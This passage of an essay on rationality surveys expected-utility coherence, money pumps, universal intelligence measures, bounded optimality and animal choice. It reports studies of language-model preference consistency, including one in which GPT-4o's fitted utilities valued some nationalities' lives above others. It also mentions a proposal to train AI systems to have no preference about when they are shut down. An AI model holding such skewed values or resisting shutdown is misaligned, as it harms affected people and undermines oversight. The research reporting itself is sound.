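But the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and most theorems attract less attention. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, all from an unreleased model. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results among them, while Quanta Magazine, according to Torres, counted 377, most of them from a single prompt. Many manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but Buzzard noted in November that for many of the results nobody had yet run the tests that compare a proof with its stated theorem and look for kernel bugs. The argument from 1979 applies much better to these manuscripts. An expert who spent a day on each would need about three working years to get through them, and few of the theorems are famous enough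 for anyone to spend weeks rewriting a bad proof.

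## Rationality as coherence

Many economists and philosophers think that the rules of rational choice, like the rules of proof, are the same for people and machines. On this view, the rules require only that an agent's preferences and probabilities be consistent, so they put almost no limit on what the agent may want. A machine that cares only about making paperclips could satisfy them as well as a doctor who cares only about her patients.

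### Four axioms and a theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known version in the 1940s. They considered an agent choosing between lotteries, where a lottery has several possible outcomes, each with a known probability. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with only one possible outcome.

They assumed four things about the agent's preferences. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if it prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, it prefers tea to water. Continuity means that such an agent is indifferent between coffee for certain and some lottery that gives it either tea or water. Independence means that mixing the same alternative into two lotteries, with the same probability, doesn't change which one the agent prefers. If it prefers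 tea to coffee, it also prefers a 30% chance of tea to a 30% chance of coffee when the other 70% is the same in both.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent satisfies all four axioms, we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. We can choose which two outcomes get 0 and 1, much as the Celsius scale assigns 0 and 100 to the freezing and boiling points of water, and the agent's preferences then determine all the other utilities.

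Suppose we assign water a utility of 0 and tea a utility of 1, and the agent is indifferent between coffee for certain and a 70% chance of tea with water otherwise. Coffee must then have a utility of 0.7. We can now predict a choice the agent has never faced. An even chance of coffee or water has an expected utility of 0.35, and a 40% chance of tea with water otherwise has an expected utility of 0.4, so the agent will choose the second.

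People often violate independence. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a choice between a million for certain and a lottery with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. But when they choose between an 11% chance of a million and a 10% chance of five million, many of the same people take the chance of five million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from both options. If nothing has a utility of 0, taking the certain million implies that 0.11 times the utility of a million is more than 0.10 times the utility of five million, and taking the chance of five million in the second choice implies the reverse.

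Allais thought this was a reason to reject the axiom. Its defenders think the people are making a mistake and so do not define rationality by how most humans choose.

### Paying to go in a circle

The usual argument for transitivity, which philosophers call the money pump, is that an agent whose preferences are not transitive can lose money for nothing. An agent might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and be willing to pay 1 to swap something for a thing it prefers. If it starts with A and 10 in cash, a trader can offer it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and it will pay 1 each time. It then has A again but only 7 in cash, and after two more rounds it has A and 1 left.

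Foreseeing all the trades might lead an agent to refuse to start, but the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2020 that foresight is not a complete defence. Suppose the agent holds A and knows that it will get up to three offers. It can first pay 1 to keep A and end the trading. If it refuses, it can swap A for B for free, which also ends the trading. If it refuses again, it can swap A for C.

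The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would take C because it prefers C to A. If it refused the second offer, it would end up with C, so it would accept B, which it prefers to C. If it refused the first offer, it would end up with B, and it would rather pay 1 and keep A. So it pays, although it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

The argument does not depend on how often agents meet such a trader. Few ever do, and some animals make intransitive choices without obvious harm. But an agent that does meet one does badly by its own standards, because it prefers more cash and ends up with A and less cash when it could have had A and all its cash.

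### An agent need not calculate

The theorem shows that an observer can describe a coherent agent as maximising expected utility, not that the agent calculates or represents utilities. A chess tablebase only looks up positions, but we could describe it as maximising a utility of 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss.

Utilities also don't explain an agent's preferences. We gave tea a higher number than coffee because the agent prefers tea, so it would be circular to say that the agent prefers tea because of the number.

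Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi observe that AI researchers usually assess the results of an agent's reasoning rather than the reasoning itself, partly because behaviour is easier to observe. Coherence fits this practice well because it can be assessed without examining the reasoning. For the same reason, a system can be coherent without being intelligible, like the imagined insurance program. Coherence does make a system easier to predict, but only for someone who has worked out its beliefs and goals.

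### Can any behaviour count as coherent?

We can make any agent look coherent if we can describe its options however we like. An agent with cyclic preferences looks incoherent because we use the same name, A, for an option in two different choices. We could say instead that it prefers "A when the alternative is B" to "B when the alternative is A", and so on. Each of these options appears in only one choice, so the preferences no longer form a cycle. We could even assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent actually does and 0 to everything else. Every agent maximises that function, and so do things that aren't agents, such as a stone rolling downhill.

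This kind of redescription can come naturally. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) recounts that the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent machine that wanted only to make paperclips couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal, and switch. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never really been to maximise paperclips. The goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer is consistent, but someone could give the same kind of answer after any change in behaviour.

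One reply is to fix the descriptions in advance. If we say that an agent cares only about drinks and money, its next choice might prove us wrong. Dennett used a similar test to deny that a lectern has beliefs. Coherence then comes in degrees, depending on how much behaviour we can predict from a short list of goals.

The philosopher John Broome has a different solution: treat two outcomes as different only if it is reasonable to prefer one to the other. A polite guest may take an apple when the bowl holds two but not when it holds only one. Her choices look inconsistent until we distinguish an apple from the last apple, and she has a good reason to care about that difference. But then rationality requires more than consistency, because somebody has to judge which differences it is reasonable to care about.

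### Having no preference

Completeness is harder to defend than transitivity. A student might have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none when the law firm offers her an extra £1,000. If she were indifferent between the two careers, the extra money would make her prefer law. Instead, she has what philosophers call a preferential gap.

A gap seems to expose her to a money pump. Suppose the law firm offers her a job with a £1,000 bonus. She gives up the offer for a place at a music college, which she may do because she prefers neither. She then gives up that place for the same law job without the bonus, which she may do for the same reason, and so loses £1,000.

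The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that she can avoid this by never choosing something worse than an option she has already turned down. Having turned down law with the bonus, she will not accept law without it. This policy never requires her to act against a preference, because she has none between law and music. Thornley concludes that agents can have incomplete preferences without being open to exploitation. He would like to apply this to AI by training systems to have no preference between being shut down sooner and later.

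Gustafsson defends the money pump in a 2022 book, arguing that a rational choice should depend only on what is still possible. By the time the student chooses between music and law without the bonus, she can no longer get the bonus. A friend with the same tastes who had never been offered it could rationally take either option, so Gustafsson would ask why the student's history should rule one of them out.

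His principle is plausible, but it goes beyond the claim that incoherent agents lose money. The student who follows Thornley's policy remembers what she has turned down and loses nothing. Her case is a counterexample to the claim that a capable machine must have complete preferences to avoid exploitation. Ideally rational agents might still ignore their past, but that claim needs a separate argument.

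### One score for every agent

A man who is certain that the world will end tonight and spends all his savings may be perfectly coherent. To measure how capable an agent is, we also have to consider how well it would do in the worlds it might face. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, propose a measure that applies to any agent at all. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn this into a formula:

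Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent, a rule that selects an action, or assigns a probability to each action, after any history. An environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a reward. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen general-purpose computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. Legg and Hutter base this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses.

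They include only computable environments because nobody could use a computer to test an agent in the others. Most of the others would also have too little structure to learn from. A computable environment can still involve chance, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities.

They also limit the total reward in any environment to 1. Without a limit of this kind, we would have to decide how much to value early rewards. If one agent earns 0.9 in every round, and another earns 0.2 while it explores for 80 rounds and then 1 in every round, the first leads 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads 936 to 900 after 1,000.

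In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. Suppose there are only two environments, each with ten rounds and a reward of 0.1 for each correct guess. In one environment both coins always land heads, and in the other they are fair. On the first reference machine, the shortest programs for these environments have 2 and 4 bits, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/16. (Real programs would be much longer.) On the second machine they have 7 bits and 1 bit, so their weights are 1/128 and 1/2.

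| Agent | Reward, always heads | Reward, fair coins | Score on first machine | Score on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.250 |
| Always guesses 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.266 | 0.133 |
| Guesses 2 until a tail appears, then 1 | 1 | 0.467 | 0.279 | 0.241 |

On the first machine, the agent that learns scores highest, at 1/4 × 1 + 1/16 × 0.467 = 0.279. On the second machine, it scores lower than an agent that always guesses 1.

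Such differences could remain even with realistic programs. The shortest programs for the same output on any two reference machines differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program can translate one machine's code into the other's. If that translator is 100 bits long, the weights could differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

Hutter himself helped to show how serious this problem is. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that someone could choose a reference machine that gives great weight to environments in which departing from some arbitrary routine means earning nothing ever again. The ideal agent, which maximises the universal score, would then follow the routine indefinitely and never find out that departing from it was safe. The paper concludes that the measure is subjective. A defender could insist on a simple reference machine, but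 would then need a standard of simplicity that doesn't depend on the choice of machine.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the simplicity weighting itself, rejecting Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor as a reason for their definition. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) argues that existing definitions of intelligence are anthropocentric and impractical for comparing humans with AI. Legg and Hutter's formula is hardly anthropocentric, since it doesn't mention humans, but it is impractical because no program can find the shortest program for every environment, so nobody can calculate the score exactly.

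### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

Although nobody can calculate universal intelligence, researchers can test whether a language model's choices fit a utility function. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 models to say which of two outcomes they preferred, answering only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented each pair of outcomes in both orders.

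They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), chosen to match the answers as closely as possible. On this account, the probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

P = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ gives the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. For example, if the averages are 1.0 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.32, then P = Φ(0.8/0.8) = Φ(1), and the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

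Larger models fitted this account better. In the largest, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

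This is good evidence that larger models give more consistent answers about what they prefer, but the method hides some inconsistency. Models sometimes answered "A" whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, because averaging over both orders made the utilities fit better. If they are right, the pattern is harmless. But if a model would still choose "A" when that option cost slightly more, a trader who controlled the order could take its money. The method also cannot detect preferential gaps, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" has no way to show that it lacks a preference. Asking again with a small bonus added to one outcome, as with the student and the law firm, would help distinguish a gap from indifference.

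One of the study's own results is evidence against growing coherence. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other amounts later, and found that larger models' answers came closer to hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter might divide a sum due in *t* months by 1 + 0.2*t* to get its present value. It would prefer $1,000 now to $1,100 next month, which it values at $917. But it would prefer $1,100 in 13 months ($306) to $1,000 in 12 months ($294). If it still discounts this way a year later, it will change its mind and take the $1,000, though only the date has changed. Exponential discounting, which reduces value by the same proportion every month, never causes such reversals.

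The study also illustrates how little coherence implies about values. In GPT-4o's fitted utilities, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, and a model's preferences could reflect that ratio and still be perfectly consistent.

### Do their mistakes point in one direction?

A coherent agent with the wrong goal should fail in a consistent way. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving models the same task at least 30 times and dividing their error into bias and variance. Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as the share of total error that comes from variance.

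Suppose two models each answer a question ten times, and the right answer is A. The first model answers B every time, so its error is entirely bias and its incoherence is 0. The second answers A four times and B, C and D twice each. On one of the study's measures, its bias is 0.48 and its variance 0.72, so its incoherence is 0.72/1.20 = 0.6. The second model is less coherent even though it is right more often.

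Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, but this does not fully explain the result, because longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent, though about as accurate.

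Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights, larger ones were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which is consistent with learning the right target before learning to reach it reliably.

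A model's incoherence can rise even when its answers vary less. If bias falls from 0.6 to 0.1 and variance falls from 0.4 to 0.2, incoherence rises from 0.4 to 0.67.

Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will more often resemble an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their tasks provide limited support for this, because most had clear right answers and the researchers saw no meaningful mismatch between what developers intended and what training rewarded. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve.

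The two studies appear to disagree about whether capability brings coherence because they measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues combined repeated answers and checked whether the result formed a consistent ranking. Hägele and colleagues measured how much repeated answers differed. When they averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number averaged. So a large model could have a stable ranking on average and still act unpredictably on a particular occasion.

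An agent in the world usually makes each choice once, and each choice changes what it can do next, so it cannot average 30 attempts at the same trade. The money-pump arguments concern such sequences of choices, but neither study offered a model a series of trades to test whether it would pay to end up where it began.

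## Rationality as fit between mind, resources and environment

Checking preferences for consistency takes time. The 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues presented to language models form more than 20 million groups of three, and a person checking one group per second for cycles would need about eight months of nonstop work. The axioms of decision theory do not account for this time. If rationality is a matter of fit, a good way of deciding has to suit the agent's time, memory, computing power and environment. Agents with different resources should then reason differently, even if they want the same things.

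### Two blades

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the computing ability of whoever faces it as the other. Studying only one blade would not explain how scissors cut. Simon had argued since the 1950s that people often satisfice, meaning that they take the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles. If every payoff of the second gamble is between $5.50 and $9.75, she may take it without looking at the remaining five.

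The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues developed Simon's idea into a theory of ecological rationality. They study heuristics, which are quick rules that ignore most of the available information, and ask in which environments each one works. For example, someone choosing between two flats might go through her reasons in order of importance and stop at the first one that favours either flat. If the reasons have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, she will always choose the same flat as someone who adds up all the weights, because each weight is greater than all the later ones combined. If the weights are 4, 3, 3 and 2, she will sometimes choose the flat with the lower total. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi list the first pattern of weights among three conditions under which simple heuristics can be accurate.

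A heuristic can also do better than a method that uses more information. In 2009 the economists Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared putting an equal share of money into each investment with 14 models that used past returns to estimate the best mix. Across seven sets of data, none of the models consistently earned a better return for the risk taken than equal shares did.

The optimising models perform poorly because they require so many estimates. With 25 investments, the standard model requires estimates of 25 average returns, 25 measures of how much each return varies and 300 measures of how pairs of returns move together. Using figures typical of the American stock market, the three economists calculated that it would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50 investments. Equal shares requires no estimates,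 so estimation errors cannot affect it.

Mark Kritzman and two colleagues replied in 2010 that optimised portfolios did better than equal shares when investors used longer records or sensible assumptions about returns. This is a good defence of optimising, but it also fits Gigerenzer's view, since the right method depends on the investor's data and assumptions. Simsek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, found that people or machines could make substantial progress in learning simple heuristics from only a few examples, so these heuristics should be most useful where data are scarce.

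### The best program a machine can run

Ecological rationality is a collection of rules and places where they work. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian gave a general definition of rationality in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They start from the problem that an agent that always took the action with the highest expected utility could exist only in trivial environments, because calculation takes time and the environment keeps changing in the meantime. A chess program might be guaranteed to find the right move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Choosing the best calculations for each decision doesn't solve the problem, because that choice takes time too and is often harder than the original decision.

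Their solution is to compare whole programs instead of actions. A machine *M* can run some set of programs, which they call *L*. Each program *l* has an expected value *V* when it runs on *M* in a set of environments *E*, some of which may be more likely than others. The bounded-optimal program is

*l*\* = the program *l* in *L* with the highest *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*)

Some program can always meet this standard, which is not true of perfect rationality. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of about 67 million different programs. At least one of them would get the best results in chess tournaments, though nobody knows which.

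Russell and Subramanian could find the best program for simpler machines, such as one that sorts mail by reading postcodes. Suppose it has three procedures for doing this, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after 6 seconds, the machine should use the 5-second procedure. A machine twice as fast should use the slowest procedure, which it can finish in 3.5 seconds.

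An unpredictable deadline changes the answer again. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the original machine has only a 30% chance of finishing the slowest procedure, so that procedure is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 5-second procedure alone is worth 0.25, as is running all three in order and using the best result available when the letter arrives.

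The definition doesn't require the best program to reason, let alone to reason in a way people can follow. Dennett had discussed how a philosophy department might choose its doctoral students, and Russell and Subramanian agree with him that the best procedure may be "neither elegant nor illuminating".

### How much thought is a decision worth?

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, calculated how much thinking an agent should do when thinking takes time. Suppose a driver must choose between a bridge and a tunnel, and the bridge has a 70% chance of being quicker. She doesn't know this figure, but she can imagine how the traffic might be, and each case she imagines has a 70% chance of favouring the bridge. If she imagines one case and acts on it, she will be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If she imagines three and goes with the majority, she will choose the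 bridge 78.4% of the time and be right 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3 ≈ 61% of the time. She cannot do better than 70%, however many cases she imagines.

Suppose two machines face a long series of such choices. Both take a second to act on a decision, but the slow machine takes a second to produce each imagined case, or sample, while the fast one takes a hundredth of a second. Each right choice earns a point. The table shows how many points each machine can expect in 1,000 seconds, first when a wrong choice loses a point and then when no points are lost for a wrong choice.

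| Samples per decision | Right choices | Slow, errors lose a point | Fast, errors lose a point | Slow, errors free | Fast, errors free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess) | 50% | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 58% | 80 | 158 | 290 | 574 |
| 3 | 61% | 57 | 221 | 153 | 596 |
| 7 | 65% | 37 | 280 | 81 | 607 |
| 17 | 68% | 20 | 314 | 38 | 585 |

When an error loses a point, the slow machine should take one sample per decision and the fast one 17. When errors carry no penalty, the fast machine should take seven and the slow one none, because even a single sample would halve the number of decisions the slow machine can make. The slow machine would score lower if it copied the fast one, even though an observer who compared only their accuracy would call the slow machine careless.

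Vul and colleagues also averaged over all the probabilities that an agent might face. They found that when an error loses as much as a success gains, one sample is best if acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling.

This may explain some puzzling results about people. When researchers asked how long a cake would bake in total if it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes, the median answer was close to the best possible estimate, but individual answers varied about as much as real baking times, as if each person had thought of one or two cakes and stopped. The pattern is consistent with people sensibly saving effort, but it doesn't show that they stop for that reason.

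### Human limits and human habits

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, uses the same approach to ask why people think as they do. People have less than a million hours in a lifetime to learn, whereas reading aloud all the text used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would take more than 5,000 years without a break. People have to recognise dangers such as tigers from only a few examples, so they must start with strong expectations about what the world is like.

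People also have only one brain each, so they divide problems into parts. A Rubik's cube can always be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but no person could remember the shortest solution for every position. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet and set goals along the way, such as completing one side. Griffiths argues that subgoals are a consequence of limited computation and that intelligence in general doesn't need them. That would explain why Go experts have found some computer moves alien. They looked for the purpose of a move that the program had chosen only because it slightly improved the chance of winning much later.

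Finally, people cannot copy the contents of one brain into another. Griffiths thinks this is why they need language and teaching, and why so much of their knowledge builds up in institutions. Engineers can copy what one machine has learned into another. Griffiths expects machines to resemble people mainly where both face the same limits, as a space probe with little power and a slow radio link to Earth would.

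Minsky drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar premises: he expected limited resources to lead all problem-solvers to the same inventions. The disagreement is partly about how tight the limits are. A complete table for the Rubik's cube would need an entry for each of about 43 quintillion positions, so even computers combine smaller tables with search. Machines must economise, as Minsky expected, but they can do far more calculation than people before they start, so they need not economise in the same places.

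Lieder and Griffiths developed resource-rational analysis, which turns bounded optimality into a method for studying people. The researcher describes the problem that some part of the mind has to solve, then proposes which basic operations the mind can use and how much time and effort each takes. The researcher then works out which procedure has the highest expected benefit after subtracting a penalty for the time and effort it is expected to take, compares that procedure with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match. People need not do this calculation themselves, because evolution and learning may already have given them a good procedure.

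One application concerns people's habit of concentrating on the best and worst things that could happen, which can make them afraid of flying or fond of lotteries. Someone who can consider only a few possibilities may do well to consider the most important ones, even though this distorts some of her decisions. Those decisions are errors by the standard of coherence, but Lieder and Griffiths would ask whether any other procedure her brain could run would do better overall.

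### Cells, ants and starlings

Biologists often judge behaviour by how well it serves an animal, without assuming that the animal thinks about it. In 2006, the zoologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three meanings of "rational". Philosophers and psychologists usually mean that a belief or action results from good reasoning. Economists mean that choices are consistent with each other. Biologists mean that behaviour maximises an animal's fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes it passes on, in the conditions in which its species evolved. A cuckoo chick that pushes eggs out of the nest is rational in the biologist's sense but not the philosopher's.

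The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single large cell that spreads over the forest floor in search of food, has no reasoning to assess. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on it, reports that it consistently chooses the better of two options that differ in only one respect, such as how nourishing they are. Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) found in *Decision-making without a brain* that the slime mould also compares options by sampling them repeatedly.

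In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) offered slime moulds foods that varied in quality and exposure to light, which slime moulds avoid. The moulds' preferences formed a consistent order, with no cycles. But as Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* describes, starved slime moulds chose their favourite of two foods more often when the researchers added a third that was worse than either. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, economists' rule that adding an option should not change how an agent ranks the others. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom is a different rule, about mixing lotteries. People do something similar to the slime moulds when an overpriced dish on a menu makes the next most expensive one look reasonable.

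*Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies* (Edwards and Pratt, 2009) reports that adding an inferior nest site did not change which of the other sites *Temnothorax* ant colonies preferred. In Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, Pratt suggests this is because each ant usually knows only one site, so it cannot make a misleading comparison. In later experiments by Takao Sasaki and Pratt, single ants that had to compare the sites themselves did change their preference when an inferior site was added.

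Colonies also seem to use their time well. Choosing the worse of two similar sites does little harm, so a rational agent should settle such choices quickly. Experiments have found that people spend longer on them, but *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* reports that colonies avoid this mistake. The idea of fit would predict these differences, since a colony of ants that each know little works differently from a single brain.

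Some apparent errors may come from how an experiment is run. Starlings can't be told what their options are, so they have to learn by trying them, and different sets of options leave them more or less hungry. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik found that adding an inferior option changed starlings' choices when it also changed how well fed they were. The effect disappeared when the researchers made sure the birds were equally well fed with or without that option.

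### When a cycle is the best policy

An animal may even do best by making choices that look like a cycle. John McNamara and two colleagues argue in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) that this can happen because food may soon disappear, or better food may soon return. Suppose an animal comes across two foods once an hour and wants as much energy as possible. There are three kinds of food:

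| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Minutes until it is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Given A and B, the animal can eat only one, because the other will be gone before it finishes, so it should eat A. Given B and C, it should start with B, because C will still be there four minutes later and it can have both. Given A and C, it should start with C, which takes only two minutes, and then eat A. An experimenter who recorded only the first food eaten would report that the animal prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

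These choices get the animal the most energy in every case. A defender of coherence can correctly reply that the animal is consistent and there is no real cycle, because it is choosing between plans such as "C, then A" and "A alone". But an observer can describe the options this way only if they know how quickly food disappears in the animal's surroundings. Without that knowledge, they could mistake good foraging for irrationality.

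Noise in the brain can have a similar effect. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues argue in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* that a way of weighing evidence that produces intransitive choices can make decisions more accurate when random brain activity corrupts them. This argument defends intransitivity only for brains with that kind of noise, so a computer that adds up evidence exactly would gain nothing by weighing it the same way.

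Some preference cycles have no known benefit. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports particular concentrations of three odours at which tiny worms preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. It traces the cycle to effects within single sensory neurons. The cycle may be a harmless side effect of a nervous system that needs few resources, or it may harm the worms in nature. Deciding between these possibilities requires evidence about how the worms live, because finding a mechanism doesn't show that it is the best one available.

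### What counts as a limit?

Critics worry that this approach can make any decision look rational. If someone makes a bad decision, a researcher can always suppose that a better one would have taken too much effort. Lieder and Griffiths themselves say that their method lets researchers adjust two things that traditional rational models do not, the mind's resources and their costs. They also acknowledge Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford's complaint that researchers have no principled way to choose which limits to assume.

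They reply that researchers must base the limits on evidence or test them. The theory can also fail such tests. In one study they discuss, researchers paid people for correctly judging which way most of the dots on a screen were moving, so participants could earn the most by balancing speed against accuracy. Participants waited for more evidence than the best policy required. The researchers had calculated that policy, so they could count the extra waiting as a departure from it.

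Limits are easier to measure in computers, whose speed and memory engineers know exactly, but someone still has to decide what belongs to the machine and what belongs to the program. If a neural network's weights are part of the program, training could have produced a better one, and we can criticise the one it produced. If the weights are part of the machine, the machine can run only one program, which is therefore the best it can run. By the same reasoning, a gambler who believes that black is due would be bounded-optimal if we counted that belief as a fixed feature of his brain.

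Calling an agent rational given its limits means little unless we also say what about the agent could have been different. This might be anything a person could have learned with practice, or any setting of a trained network's weights. These standards give different verdicts, but a claim that an agent is rational can be false under either, which answers the objection that the approach excuses everything.

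### Success at what?

Judging fit also requires a standard of success, which the theory doesn't supply. Russell and Subramanian say that the utility function is external to the agent and defines the problem its designer has to solve. For a mail sorter, the designer decides that letters should reach the right bin. The designer must also choose the set of environments and their probabilities, much as Legg and Hutter's measure requires a choice of reference machine.

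This matters when people disagree about what a system is for. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that language models can seem irrational because people judge them by something other than what their training rewarded. If a text is full of false claims, a model trained only to predict text may do well to continue with another. A reader who wants the truth will call this a mistake, and can be right even if the model did well by the standard of its training.

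*Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) objects that maximising utility is not enough for rationality. If we judge people by whether they maximise the right utility, it argues, we can no longer say that someone acted rationally but unethically. It also argues that AI researchers' standard of rationality is based on a description of how humans reason. This second objection is weak against bounded optimality, which doesn't require an agent to reason like a human, or even to reason. It is more plausible when applied to goals, since people choose what most machines are supposed to achieve.

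Defenders can answer that a standard from outside need not be a human one, since biologists did not choose what makes a slime mould survive. Defenders can also let the agent's own preferences set the standard, as economists do, though those preferences must then be consistent enough to serve as one. Either way, fit has the same limit as instrumental rationality in general, because it concerns how an agent should pursue its ends with what it has, and not which ends it should pursue.

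Beliefs are a harder case for the view. Suppose a goalkeeper is certain that he will save the next penalty, although he has saved only one in five. His confidence may help him move faster and save a few more. If it does, his certainty is good for him to have by the standard of fit, because it improves his results. But his record gives him no grounds for it, and many philosophers would call it irrational for that reason alone.

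## Rationality as answering to reasons

The goalkeeper's certainty helps him save penalties, but nothing in his record gives him a reason to be certain. *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons* (Niederl and Virányi, 2026) follows the usual definition of a reason as a fact that favours some response. The fact that a building is on fire favours leaving it, and the fact that rain is falling favours believing that it is raining. Many philosophers think that a being, however good its results, is rational only if it can recognise such facts as reasons, give them to others and assess the ones that others give.

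Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, point out that if being rational only meant achieving a goal efficiently, an addict who takes as much of a drug as possible would be rational. If it meant biological fitness, every successful plant would be rational too. Philosophers who call someone rational usually have in mind a person like Sherlock Holmes, who weighs the evidence to work out who committed a crime.

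### A parrot that says "red"

Suppose someone trains a parrot to say "red" whenever it sees something red, and it never makes a mistake. The American philosopher Robert Brandom asks how the parrot differs from a person who reports that something is red. He calls this the difference between sentience, the ability to sense things, and sapience, the ability to understand them. The person knows that if a ball is red, it is coloured and not green all over. She also knows that she should take her report back if the ball turns out to be white and lit by a red lamp. The parrot draws no conclusions from "red" and doesn't use information about lamps to correct its report.

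Brandom was developing an idea of Wilfrid Sellars, who wrote in 1956 that to call something knowledge is to place it in the "logical space of reasons", where people justify their claims and must be able to do so. According to Sellars, in *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, even recognising that something looks green takes the concept of being green, which involves knowing in what conditions to look at a thing to tell its colour. He imagined an assistant selling ties in a shop with new electric lighting. The assistant insists that a tie is green until a friend takes it outside and the assistant sees that it is blue. After that he learns to say that such a tie only looks green indoors.

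Brandom describes conversation as a "game of giving and asking for reasons". A speaker who says that the bridge is closed commits herself to what follows, for instance that the bus cannot cross it. She must also defend the claim if someone asks how she knows. If she answers that she has just seen the barriers, the others may repeat the claim on her authority. If she has no answer, or if someone has just driven across, she should withdraw it. The players keep track of what each has claimed and is entitled to claim.

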